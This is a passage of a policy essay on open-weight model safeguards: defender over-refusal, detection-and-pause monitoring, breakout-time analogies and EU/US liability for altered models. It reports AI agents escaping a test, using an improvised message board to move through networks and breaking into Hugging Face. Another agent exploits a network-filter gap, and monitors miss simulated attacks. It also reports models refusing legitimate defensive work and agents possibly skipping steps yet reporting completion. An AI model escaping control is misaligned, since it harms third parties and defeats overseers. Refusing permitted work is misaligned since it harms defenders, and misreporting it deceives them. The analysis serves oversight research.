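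The rate was 30.5% for requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% for other requests. It was also higher when students explained that they were defenders or that the competition was authorised, at 21.8% compared with 11.6% for requests without such an explanation. When the researchers removed the explanation and sent the same requests again, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues think the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. It is sensible for a model to ignore an unproven claim of authority, since an attacker can type the same words, but treating the claim as grounds for suspicion penalises people for being open.

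The overall refusal rate of 12.2% is close to the 0.13 that Commey assumed for f, but they are different quantities. A student who gets a refusal can reword the request or ask a colleague, so a 12% refusal rate prevents less than 12% of the work. An automated agent may have no such alternative. Campbell and colleagues worry that an agent could skip the refused step and report the job as complete.

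Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to help with 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o with 10.2%, and the open-weight Llama 3.3 with 6.6%. Commey's formula is about open-weight models, so Llama's rate is the relevant one. With f at 0.066, the safeguards break even at 18% deterrence instead of 33%. If requests for every defensive task failed as often as those for system hardening, the safeguards could not break even. Newer models may refuse more or less often than these did.

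Hugging Face's security team met the same problem in a real emergency in July 2026, when an AI agent broke into part of the company's production systems. The agent turned out to be running on OpenAI models that had got out of a test. To find out what it had done, the team tried to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the safeguards on commercial models blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

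The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own computers, and within hours finished an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords inside the company. No model had refused to analyse a log in the student competition, so a test with milder material would have missed the problem.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends that defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one. Commey points out that nobody measured how often the hosted models refused or how long it would have taken to get an exception from the provider. The case is mainly an argument against safeguards that a defender cannot remove. It supports publishing weights but does not settle whether the published weights should refuse by default.

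### False confidence

Safeguards can also do harm by making buyers and regulators careless. A hospital that reads that a model rarely gives harmful answers may decide it doesn't need its own filter. A government may allow a model's release merely because the model refuses dangerous requests in a test.

There is little direct evidence of how common this is. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) examines the related possibility that a system which sometimes refuses seems cautious, which makes people trust its other answers more. The paper is about users' trust in the accuracy of answers, and buyers' trust in a safeguard might not respond the same way.

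Commey's formula has no term for false confidence, but it can be used to calculate how much harm false confidence would have to cause to cancel an advantage of 0.51. At a discount rate of 0.35, that advantage is worth about 0.18 a year. It would vanish if misplaced trust in the safeguards led to that much extra harm each year, which is 29% of the harm that Commey assigns to undeterred opportunistic misuse. A developer can reduce the harm from misplaced trust without changing the model by stating plainly how long the safeguards take to remove.

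### Do weak barriers add up?

Campbell and colleagues come closest to saying that removable safeguards are mostly for show. They argue that the safeguards burden defenders, while attackers can use jailbreaks or unrestricted models and "face no such constraints". Developers may therefore make the risk look smaller while increasing it. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder were harsher about protections that a determined user could get past.

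Hughes and colleagues, by contrast, found that safeguards have clear benefits "even where they are fairly easily circumvented", because the added cost and trouble keep offenders from working on a large scale. Most cybercrime is a business with thin profits, so a small cost on each of a thousand fraudulent accounts can make the scheme unprofitable. The researchers accept that safeguards cannot deter a motivated attacker.

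Hughes and colleagues have the better evidence on whether safeguards hinder attackers. Campbell and colleagues studied only defenders and assumed that attackers were unaffected, whereas the forum posts contain years of complaints from offenders whose jailbreaks had stopped working. Campbell and colleagues also want developers to keep safeguards, but they want models that judge a request by its purpose and tests that count wrongful refusals as failures.

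Much of the remaining disagreement comes from failing to distinguish safeguards that people must get around repeatedly from those they only have to remove once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people are willing to spend an average of 40 hours getting around a safeguard, and that finding a working jailbreak for a hosted model takes two hours. If the provider blocks each jailbreak within a week, someone who wants to use the model for a year has to spend 104 hours finding new ones, which would deter 93% of people. If removing the refusals from an open-weight model also takes two hours, that work only has to be done once, and only 5% would give up.

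Safeguards in the weights do not add up if one procedure removes them all. In this illustration, five separate ten-minute obstacles would deter about 2% of people, but a ready-made copy removes all five at once. Most of the barriers that still add up for an open-weight model are outside it: the cost of hardware, the skill needed to get useful work from the model, the danger of downloading malware, and platform rules that make altered copies harder to find. If a business sells online access to an altered model, its customers don't need the hardware or the download, so they have little to overcome except their own lack of skill.

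## When delay leaves time to detect and respond

A barrier that deters nobody can still prevent harm if it holds people up until someone stops them. Burglars with the right tools can get into any safe eventually, so testing laboratories rate safes by how many minutes they hold out, and banks connect them to an alarm. Switching friction can protect in the same way if

S > D + R,

where S is the time the switch takes, D is the time until someone notices it, and R is the time they then need to stop it. There also has to be someone who is able to stop it. An alarm does little for a bank if the police can't come.

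D is partly a matter of luck. Suppose that detection takes one day on average and is equally likely at any moment, however long the switch has already been under way. The chance that someone notices before the switch is complete is then

1 − e^(−t/T),

where t is the length of the switch and T is the average detection time. The last column of the table adds a defender who needs 12 hours to act after noticing.

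| Length of the switch | Noticed before it is complete | Noticed and stopped in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 0% |
| 1 day | 63% | 39% |
| 1 week | 99.9% | 99.8% |

These figures are only illustrative, but they show why modest improvements in tamper resistance help so little here. Making a ten-minute switch take an hour raises the chance of noticing it from 0.7% to about 4%. Keeping the switch at ten minutes but cutting the average detection time from a day to ten minutes would raise the chance to 63%.

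Neither change helps if nobody can see the switch. A person who alters a downloaded model at home sends no signal to its developer, so the chance of detection may be zero however long the work takes. If defenders can see only a share v of all switches, the chance becomes v × (1 − e^(−t/T)), which cannot exceed v even with a very long delay.

### Breakout time and missiles off alert

Arms control negotiators have long relied on this reasoning. A country that enriches uranium for power stations can use the same centrifuges to enrich it further for a bomb. Its breakout time is how long it would need to produce enough material for one bomb. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* asks how fast a country could do this, whether anyone would detect the attempt before it was complete, and whether anyone could stop it. These questions correspond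 to S, D and R.

The US officials who negotiated the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran (JCPOA) had instructions to extend breakout time to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). The agreement limited Iran to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, and to 5,060 centrifuges of the least capable design. Before the agreement, Iran had 12,000 kilograms, enriched to as much as nearly 20%, and 19,000 centrifuges. Under the new limits, Iran would have more enrichment left to do and would do it more slowly. According to Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*, breakout time increased from two or three months to more than 12. The agreement also provided for monitoring, so that inspectors would quickly detect any breakout attempt.

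Inspectors would need much less than a year to notice, but governments might take months to agree on sanctions or prepare for military action. Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* recounts that supporters of the agreement valued the year as a buffer for this purpose, while critics complained that the buffer was only a year and would last only for the agreement's first decade. The estimate also leaves out the time needed to turn the material into a working weapon. Reported times for removing a model's refusals, such as ten minutes, similarly leave out the time needed to cause harm with the model. But inspectors and spies can keep watching a country during the extra time, while usually nobody is watching a private copy of a model.

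Both the delay and the chance of detection can shrink later. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, and Iran then began to exceed the agreement's limits. Arms Control Association (2021) puts breakout time at three to four months in December 2020. By November 2024 it was a week or less, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency warned that delays to its inspections would make it hard to detect a breakout promptly.

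Proposals to take nuclear missiles off alert apply the idea to weapons that already exist. The United States and Russia keep many missiles ready to launch within minutes of an order. Storing the warheads away from the missiles, for example, would make a launch take hours or days. Here the delay would guard mainly against mistakes, by giving officials time to discover that a warning of attack was false.

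### The race to restore readiness

The main objection to such delays is that a crisis could start a race to undo them. Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, raised this objection to complete nuclear abolition in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009). In a passage quoted in a Marginal Revolution post of the same title (2009), he pictured ten or more countries with plans to rebuild their weapons at a moment's notice and to strike one another's nuclear facilities first. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", he wrote, because whoever got the first few weapons could use them to coerce or disarm the others.

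A longer delay does not remove this danger. Suppose two rivals each need 30 days to rearm and would take two days to notice the other's preparations and respond in kind. Whichever starts first will have weapons two days before the other. If rearming took 90 days, the lead would still be two days. The extra two months would give diplomats more time, but the temptation to go first depends on the lead, and only faster detection or a faster decision to respond can shorten the lead.

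One reply is to decide in advance how to respond to a violation. The defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, in a 2012 Brookings paper, is sceptical of abolition but does not oppose it, and wants any treaty to include clear rules for how major powers might rearm if someone breaks it. A government with such rules would lose less time arguing about its response, so a violator could expect a smaller lead. The objection is also weaker against taking missiles off alert than against abolition, because a country that keeps some weapons where an enemy can't destroy them, such as on submarines, can retaliate even if it loses the race. Its rival therefore gains much less by starting first.

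### Where software differs

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples is harder to detect than enriching uranium. An enrichment plant is a large building with machines that inspectors can count and uranium they can weigh. Fine-tuning can take a few minutes on a single processor, and from outside it looks like any other computing, so an inspector would have to know what was on the machine to recognize it.

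Each new bomb also needs as much material as the last, so a government that responds too late to prevent the first can still hope to prevent the tenth. But someone who has made one altered copy of an AI system can make a thousand more at almost no cost. Once the first copy is public, the only response left is to limit its spread.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal that would let governments respond even to private copies. The Center for a New American Security, a US research institute, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. Withdrawing the authorisation would stop whatever was running on the chip. Versions of the technology exist, but the institute acknowledges that manufacturers would have to secure them against skilled attackers and that countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into every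 advanced chip. Someone would still have to find out which chips to switch off, and the system would not cover small models that run on ordinary computers.

### Noticing without stopping

The detection condition is much easier to meet when a model runs on its developer's own computers, because the developer can watch what the model does and cut it off. But the developer still has to act on what it sees. OpenAI had several chances to act on the behavior of its agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

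In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other instances of agents going online without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

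Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

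The alert on 27 June gave staff 11 days to respond before the main attack began, but they judged it not serious enough to act on, so faster detection would not have helped then. OpenAI identified the cause 12 days after the main attack began, far too late to prevent anything.

### A pause as the default

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, describes monitoring in stages. Small detectors check a model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything worrying to larger automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they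 can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The second half-hour is the more important change. In June the agent's work went on because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, staff who are still unsure after 30 minutes should stop it, which is much closer to a fail-safe default, although the people on call can still make mistakes.

The two limits add up to an hour, plus the time it takes to carry out the pause. They don't include the time before the monitoring system first flags the activity. An agent that needs several hours to break out of its test environment would probably leave enough time, but one that needs ten minutes would not. According to Axios, OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That would have been ample time, although OpenAI made this estimate about its own system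 after it knew what to look for.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as Sol. It extended the requirement to all use of its stronger Astra model with tools after concluding on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. That is a lot for a company short of processors, and a smaller developer might be tempted to monitor only part of its work.

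*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training found a gap in the network filter and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert came about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

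The incident was detected well within the target time, but the pause came about two hours later than the 30-minute rule would allow. That would have been too late to prevent any harm the agent could have completed in about 160 minutes. OpenAI afterwards paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved.

The company has also built a central system for stopping research work. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails, so an agent could not keep running by disabling it. This addresses the step that failed in September. Nearly all the remaining delay is in noticing a problem and deciding what to do, and OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. Automation would remove the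 half-hour of deliberation, but it would also stop legitimate work whenever the monitor raised a false alarm.

Monitors can also miss an attack completely. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight attacks every time, 12 some of the time and 20 never. If those figures carried over to real attacks, delay would help with the 12, because a slower attack gives the monitor more chances to catch it. The 20 it never caught are like private copies, in that slowing them down would not help unless someone found another way to detect them.

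### Stopping a model that people depend on

Deciding to stop also takes longer when stopping could itself do harm. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted model to check drug doses and a bank uses the same model to screen payments for fraud. If the provider learns that the model may be dangerous, cutting it off could harm patients and let fraud through. The provider may well wait for better evidence, and that wait adds to R.

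Safe fallback modes are meant to make stopping an AI system less disruptive. Under these proposals, the provider prepares a weaker but more trusted system in advance and moves customers to it in an emergency. For the drug checks, the fallback might be an older model with instructions adapted to it, or pharmacists with a printed procedure. The provider and its customers have to test the change beforehand, because an untested substitute may fail when it is needed. A customer that relies on AI to detect intruders would also need extra staff on call, since attackers might take advantage of the weaker system.

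Anthropic already uses a form of fallback for individual requests, when a classifier sends a question from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. When Fable 5 as a whole was suspended in June, customers could switch to older models that stayed available, but they had only hours to do so. Advocates of fallback want regulators to require it for critical uses. They argue that a provider and its customers save money by leaving it out, while everyone else would suffer much of the harm from a disaster.

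US lawmakers have focused on the power to stop a model. Stan describes a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. A bill by Senator John Kennedy would leave control of the shutdown switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. That month, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order telling state officials to work towards such a switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Regular checks seem justified, because OpenAI's automatic stop failed two days after Newsom signed the order. Experts also doubt that one switch would be enough, because large models run in many data centres, which are designed to keep working if any one of them is lost, and a company may not control them all.

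### How long defenders have before open models catch up

Delay can also protect society when nobody can stop the misuser, if it comes before anyone publishes the weights and defenders use it to repair whatever the misuser would attack. New cyber capabilities have so far appeared first in hosted models. Until an open-weight model catches up, defenders with access to the hosted models can find and fix flaws in their own software. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this period preparation time.

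In July 2026, AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, based on two kinds of test. In the first, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks and matched each open-weight model to the earliest hosted model that did about as well. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese developer, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The seven-month figure comes from the second kind of test, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

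The trend is less certain than the individual measurements. The 2026 figure is based on only two open-weight models, and AISI regards its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But the lag could be longer for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two hosted models released in April that were among the largest jumps AISI had measured. AISI could not predict from its results how soon an open-weight model would match them.

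When an open-weight model catches up, it may also be much cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The price of one attempt with Opus therefore buys about 70 with DeepSeek. In the months before an open-weight model catches up, defenders therefore have to fix minor weaknesses in small organisations as well as serious flaws in important systems.

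### Whether defenders finish first

A developer can lengthen the preparation time by giving selected defenders a model before it publishes the weights. Commey derives the chance that this works. The defenders have to put their protection in place before the developer publishes and before attackers get an equivalent model from somewhere else. Let m be the rate at which defenders finish, s the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and t the length of the early access, all measured in years. At any moment u, the chance that attackers still have nothing is e^(−su), and the chance that defenders finish in the next instant is m e^(−mu) du. Adding up these products from 0 to t gives

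m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)t)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders finish before the attackers if the developer waits forever. The second is the detection formula from the start of this section, but with two events that could end the wait instead of one.

Commey sets m = 2.5 and s = 0.95, so defenders need almost five months on average and attackers a little over a year. Commey calls these values illustrative assumptions, and nobody has measured either. With these values, two weeks of early access gives defenders about a 9% chance of finishing first, and six months gives about 60%. Even unlimited early access would give only 72%, because attackers would sometimes find a substitute before defenders were ready.

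By this measure, a two-week delay like GLM-5.3's is too short for most defensive work, though it can be long enough to test a model's own safeguards. The main problem is how slowly defenders work. If they finished in one month on average instead of five, they would have a 36% chance of finishing in time with a two-week delay and a 93% chance with a six-month delay. Helping maintainers test and install fixes faster could therefore help more than extending the delay by a few weeks.

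A long wait can also protect less than it seems to. In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months. A year of early access gives defenders an 11% chance of finishing first, and waiting longer adds almost nothing.

The same deployment rate gives a rough estimate of how much a shorter lag reduces defenders' chance of finishing in time. Suppose attackers have no substitute until an open-weight model catches up, and defenders get the hosted model on the day it comes out. With m = 2.5, that chance is 71% to 88% if the lag is six to ten months, and 57% to 77% if it is four to seven. Real defenders would do worse, because many wait weeks for approval to use the hosted model, and some attackers will steal or build a substitute early.

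Commey's formula also treats defence as a single job that is either finished or not. In practice, one company may install a fix on the first day while another never hears of it, and some fixes don't work. The formula leaves out leaks too, although each additional organisation that receives a model early is another place someone could steal it from.

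## Who is legally responsible for an altered model

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights. A hobbyist removes the model's refusals and uploads the result to a public platform, and a small business builds a product on the altered copy. If the product helps someone commit a crime, the developer, the hobbyist, the platform and the business all played a part. The European Union's detailed rules for dividing duties among them leave most of those duties with the developer.

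### The one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which is usually the company that develops it and first supplies it in the EU under its own name. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Providers of such models must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

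The Act does not specify when someone who alters a model becomes the provider of the altered version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), the Commission, which enforces these rules, considers a modifier to be a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Meeting this criterion is only a sign that the broader test may apply, although the Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as the whole test. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

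Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the compute used to train it originally. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data, so for a single model it is enough to compare the amounts of text. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens to try to teach their filtered models biology, which was an unusually long attack. The original training used 550 billion tokens, and a third of that is about 183 billion, or 600 times as much as the attack used. The method of Arditi and colleagues involves no further training.

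A modifier who cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fixed threshold: a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A processor that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 106 years to reach the higher threshold and just over a year to reach the lower one. By comparison, Volkov removed the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model in 30 minutes.

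The Commission chose the threshold for larger modifications, which it expects to involve a lot of new data and to change the systemic risk in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It accepts that few modifications currently meet it. But a developer can easily foresee that someone will remove a published model's refusals, so the Commission's reasoning suggests that the developer should plan for this.

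The broader test might still cover a small modification. A ten-minute change that made a very capable model willing to help with weapons could arguably count as a significant change in systemic risk. The person who made it would then have to notify the Commission and reduce the risk, probably by restoring safeguards like the ones they had removed. But the compute criterion weighs against this reading, and only a determined regulator would be likely to argue for it.

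### Other duties on modifiers and users

The AI Act now has one set of rules that can apply to an altered system however little computing the change took. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The regulation's text, published by the Council of the EU (2026), prohibits anyone from supplying a system intended to produce such material. A supplier also breaks the ban if a system foreseeably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Users break the ban if they use any system for this purpose, including by getting around its safeguards.

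Someone who removes an image generator's safeguards and sells it as a "nudifier" clearly falls under the ban. The original developer's position is less clear, because the ban on systems with inadequate safeguards applies only if they can produce the material "without requiring significant technical modification". A change made in ten minutes with a free program might count as significant because it rewrites the weights, or might not because it takes so little effort.

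If courts judge responsibility by the effort needed to alter a model, refusal training alone may not be enough for an open-weight image generator, and its developer might also have to remove harmful material from the training data. If they judge it by the change to the weights, the developer may have little liability for what others do to its model. The regulation lists both refusal training and data cleaning as possible safeguards. Under it, how far a developer must go to correct misuse also depends on how the system was released, including whether it was released as open source.

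The ban covers AI systems, but a file of weights alone may count only as a model. Supplying a product must also be part of a commercial activity, though it can be free. A startup that sells access to an altered model meets that condition, but a hobbyist who uploads one for fun may not. The Act doesn't treat people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers (its term for those who use a system under their own authority), so their conduct is left to ordinary criminal law. The new ban does not prevent prosecution under other laws.

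A business that runs an altered model can also take on duties because of how it uses the model. For example, the AI Act treats ranking job applicants as high-risk, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a provider's obligations can pass to distributors, importers or deployers in such cases. The EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk uses until 2 December 2027. The Commission's draft guidance treats a provider that describes a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude high-risk uses as having intended them. A seller who advertises that an altered system will do anything could therefore struggle to deny responsibility for such uses.

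The law firm Akerman advises businesses that run open-weight models to control who can modify the weights and to address altered models in their supplier contracts. It considers a business's own controls, rather than the model's training, the main safeguard when the business runs the model itself. The advice is sensible even where no law requires it, because a business may not know that its supplier has removed a model's refusals.

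The Commission's guidelines do not affect liability law, which decides who must compensate a victim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. The directive sets no compute threshold, but it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company selling an altered model could have to pay for injuries caused by a defect in it, even though the hobbyist who altered it might owe nothing under the directive.

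### What the EU expects of developers

The Act does not tell developers of models with systemic risk exactly how to reduce the risk. They can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the group of experts that drafted its safety chapter. The chairs expected only about 5 to 15 providers to face these duties, according to their statement on a website run by the Future of Life Institute.

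Developers who sign the code agree to complete a full risk assessment before they release a model. They must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and reduce the risk if the model exceeds it. They also recognise the importance of working with people who modify their models. The code's fifth commitment covers foreseeable alteration most directly, calling for safeguards robust enough to withstand pressure such as fine-tuning attacks, given how the developer plans to release the model. No known method makes an open-weight model's refusals withstand a determined attack of this kind, so a developer that takes the commitment seriously would have to show that the model is acceptably safe without its refusals, or not publish the weights.

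The code also offers phased access as an option, which Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, lists with refusal training among the code's example safeguards. A developer starts with registered users of a hosted model and opens access further if monitoring goes well. This gives the developer evidence about misuse while it can still decide against wider access. But the monitoring only covers use of the model with its safeguards on, so it may reveal little about what an altered copy would do.

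The code requires signatories to review their safety plans at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think their safeguards are becoming materially less effective. Once a model's weights are public, such a review can only improve the next release. Developers must also protect weights against theft until they publish them. This duty does not cover a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, so each open release can lower the security the code requires for other models.

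Companies can rely on the code to show how they comply with the Act, but following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026 for breaches of the general-purpose model rules. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

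Open-source developers can be exempt from three duties: documenting the model for the authorities, documenting it for businesses that build on it, and appointing a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model under its licence, and not charge for it. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, so a developer can't avoid the Act's safety duties by publishing a very capable model's weights. But developers of open-weight models without systemic risk have no safety duties under these rules to begin with, so they could publish a model without any refusal training.

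A developer can also restrict dangerous uses through the licence. The Commission allows proportionate safety terms in an open-source licence, but they are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's models had been used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

### Rules in the United States

The US federal government's main testing programme for advanced models does not cover open-weight models. President Trump ordered a framework for pre-release testing in June 2026, and participation is voluntary. On 4 August, officials told AI companies that open-weight models were exempt but that they were considering including them, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the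 framework.

The exemption covers open-weight models, for which testing before release matters most because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. Companies often use hosted and open-weight models together, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the exemption makes their overall risk harder to assess. The article also reports the objection that unpredictable restrictions on US models could push businesses and governments towards Chinese ones. CAISI tests foreign open-weight models outside this framework, and NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. However, CAISI cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights.

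The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is also voluntary. It places no duty on outsiders who alter a signatory's model.

State law is binding but covers few developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These companies must publish a report when they release a new model of this size, and they normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents.

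SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, but neither it nor the EU law requires safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Neither law probably applies to someone who only removes a model's refusals, because that person uses far too little computing. A company subject to both laws can prepare much of the paperwork together. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample document that draws on both the EU code and SB 53.

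### Proposals for new rules

*Release conditional on worst-case testing* would allow a developer to publish weights only if testers acting as attackers could not make the model too dangerous. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way voluntarily. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company judged the result by its own changing standards, without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. A law requiring independent testing would address both problems wherever regulators could enforce it.

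The rule would also need a risk limit. A limit based on marginal risk would loosen with each new open release. A fixed limit would avoid this, but it might block a model no more dangerous than one people could already download.

Özcan and colleagues favour *tiered release*, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Developers could publish weaker models freely but give the weights of the most dangerous ones only to verified users for approved purposes.

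The difficulty is that every verified user could leak the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 organisations receive them and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Giving the weights to only 20 organisations would reduce this to about 2%, but most of the people who benefit from open weights would lose access. Tiered release therefore works best for a small group or as a temporary stage before full publication. Someone must also decide who qualifies, and a small research group may find it harder than a large company to show that it does.

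Duties on hosting platforms could make altered copies harder to find. The Commission currently treats the person who uploads a model as its provider, not the platform that hosts it. The AI Act also leaves the EU's existing liability rules for online intermediaries unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Under those rules, a host is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. An altered language model isn't necessarily illegal, so the host may not have to remove it.

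A new law could require platforms to remove certain altered models, label them clearly or check who downloads them. It would mostly affect casual misusers. But platforms would still have to judge each maker's intent, and would probably remove too much if they were fined for every mistake. GitHub hosts Heretic, a tool for removing safeguards from models. According to Akerman, GitHub allows code that could be misused because it has educational value and benefits security research. If the law covered altered models but left such tools available, anyone could still make an altered copy in minutes.

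*Liability for those who distribute altered copies* would make people who remove a safeguard and share the result pay for the harm it causes. It would work best against companies, which are identifiable and have customers and money. An anonymous hobbyist in another country has little to fear from a lawsuit and may be unable to pay for serious harm. A victim would also have to identify the copy the offender used and show that it contributed to the harm, which is difficult when thousands of similar copies are available.

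Strict liability would make it easier for victims to win lawsuits, because they would not have to prove carelessness. It could also deter researchers from sharing altered models that others need to check their results. A narrower rule could apply only to people who sell altered models or advertise them for crime. It would exempt most hobbyists but cover the businesses that let people use altered models they could not run themselves.
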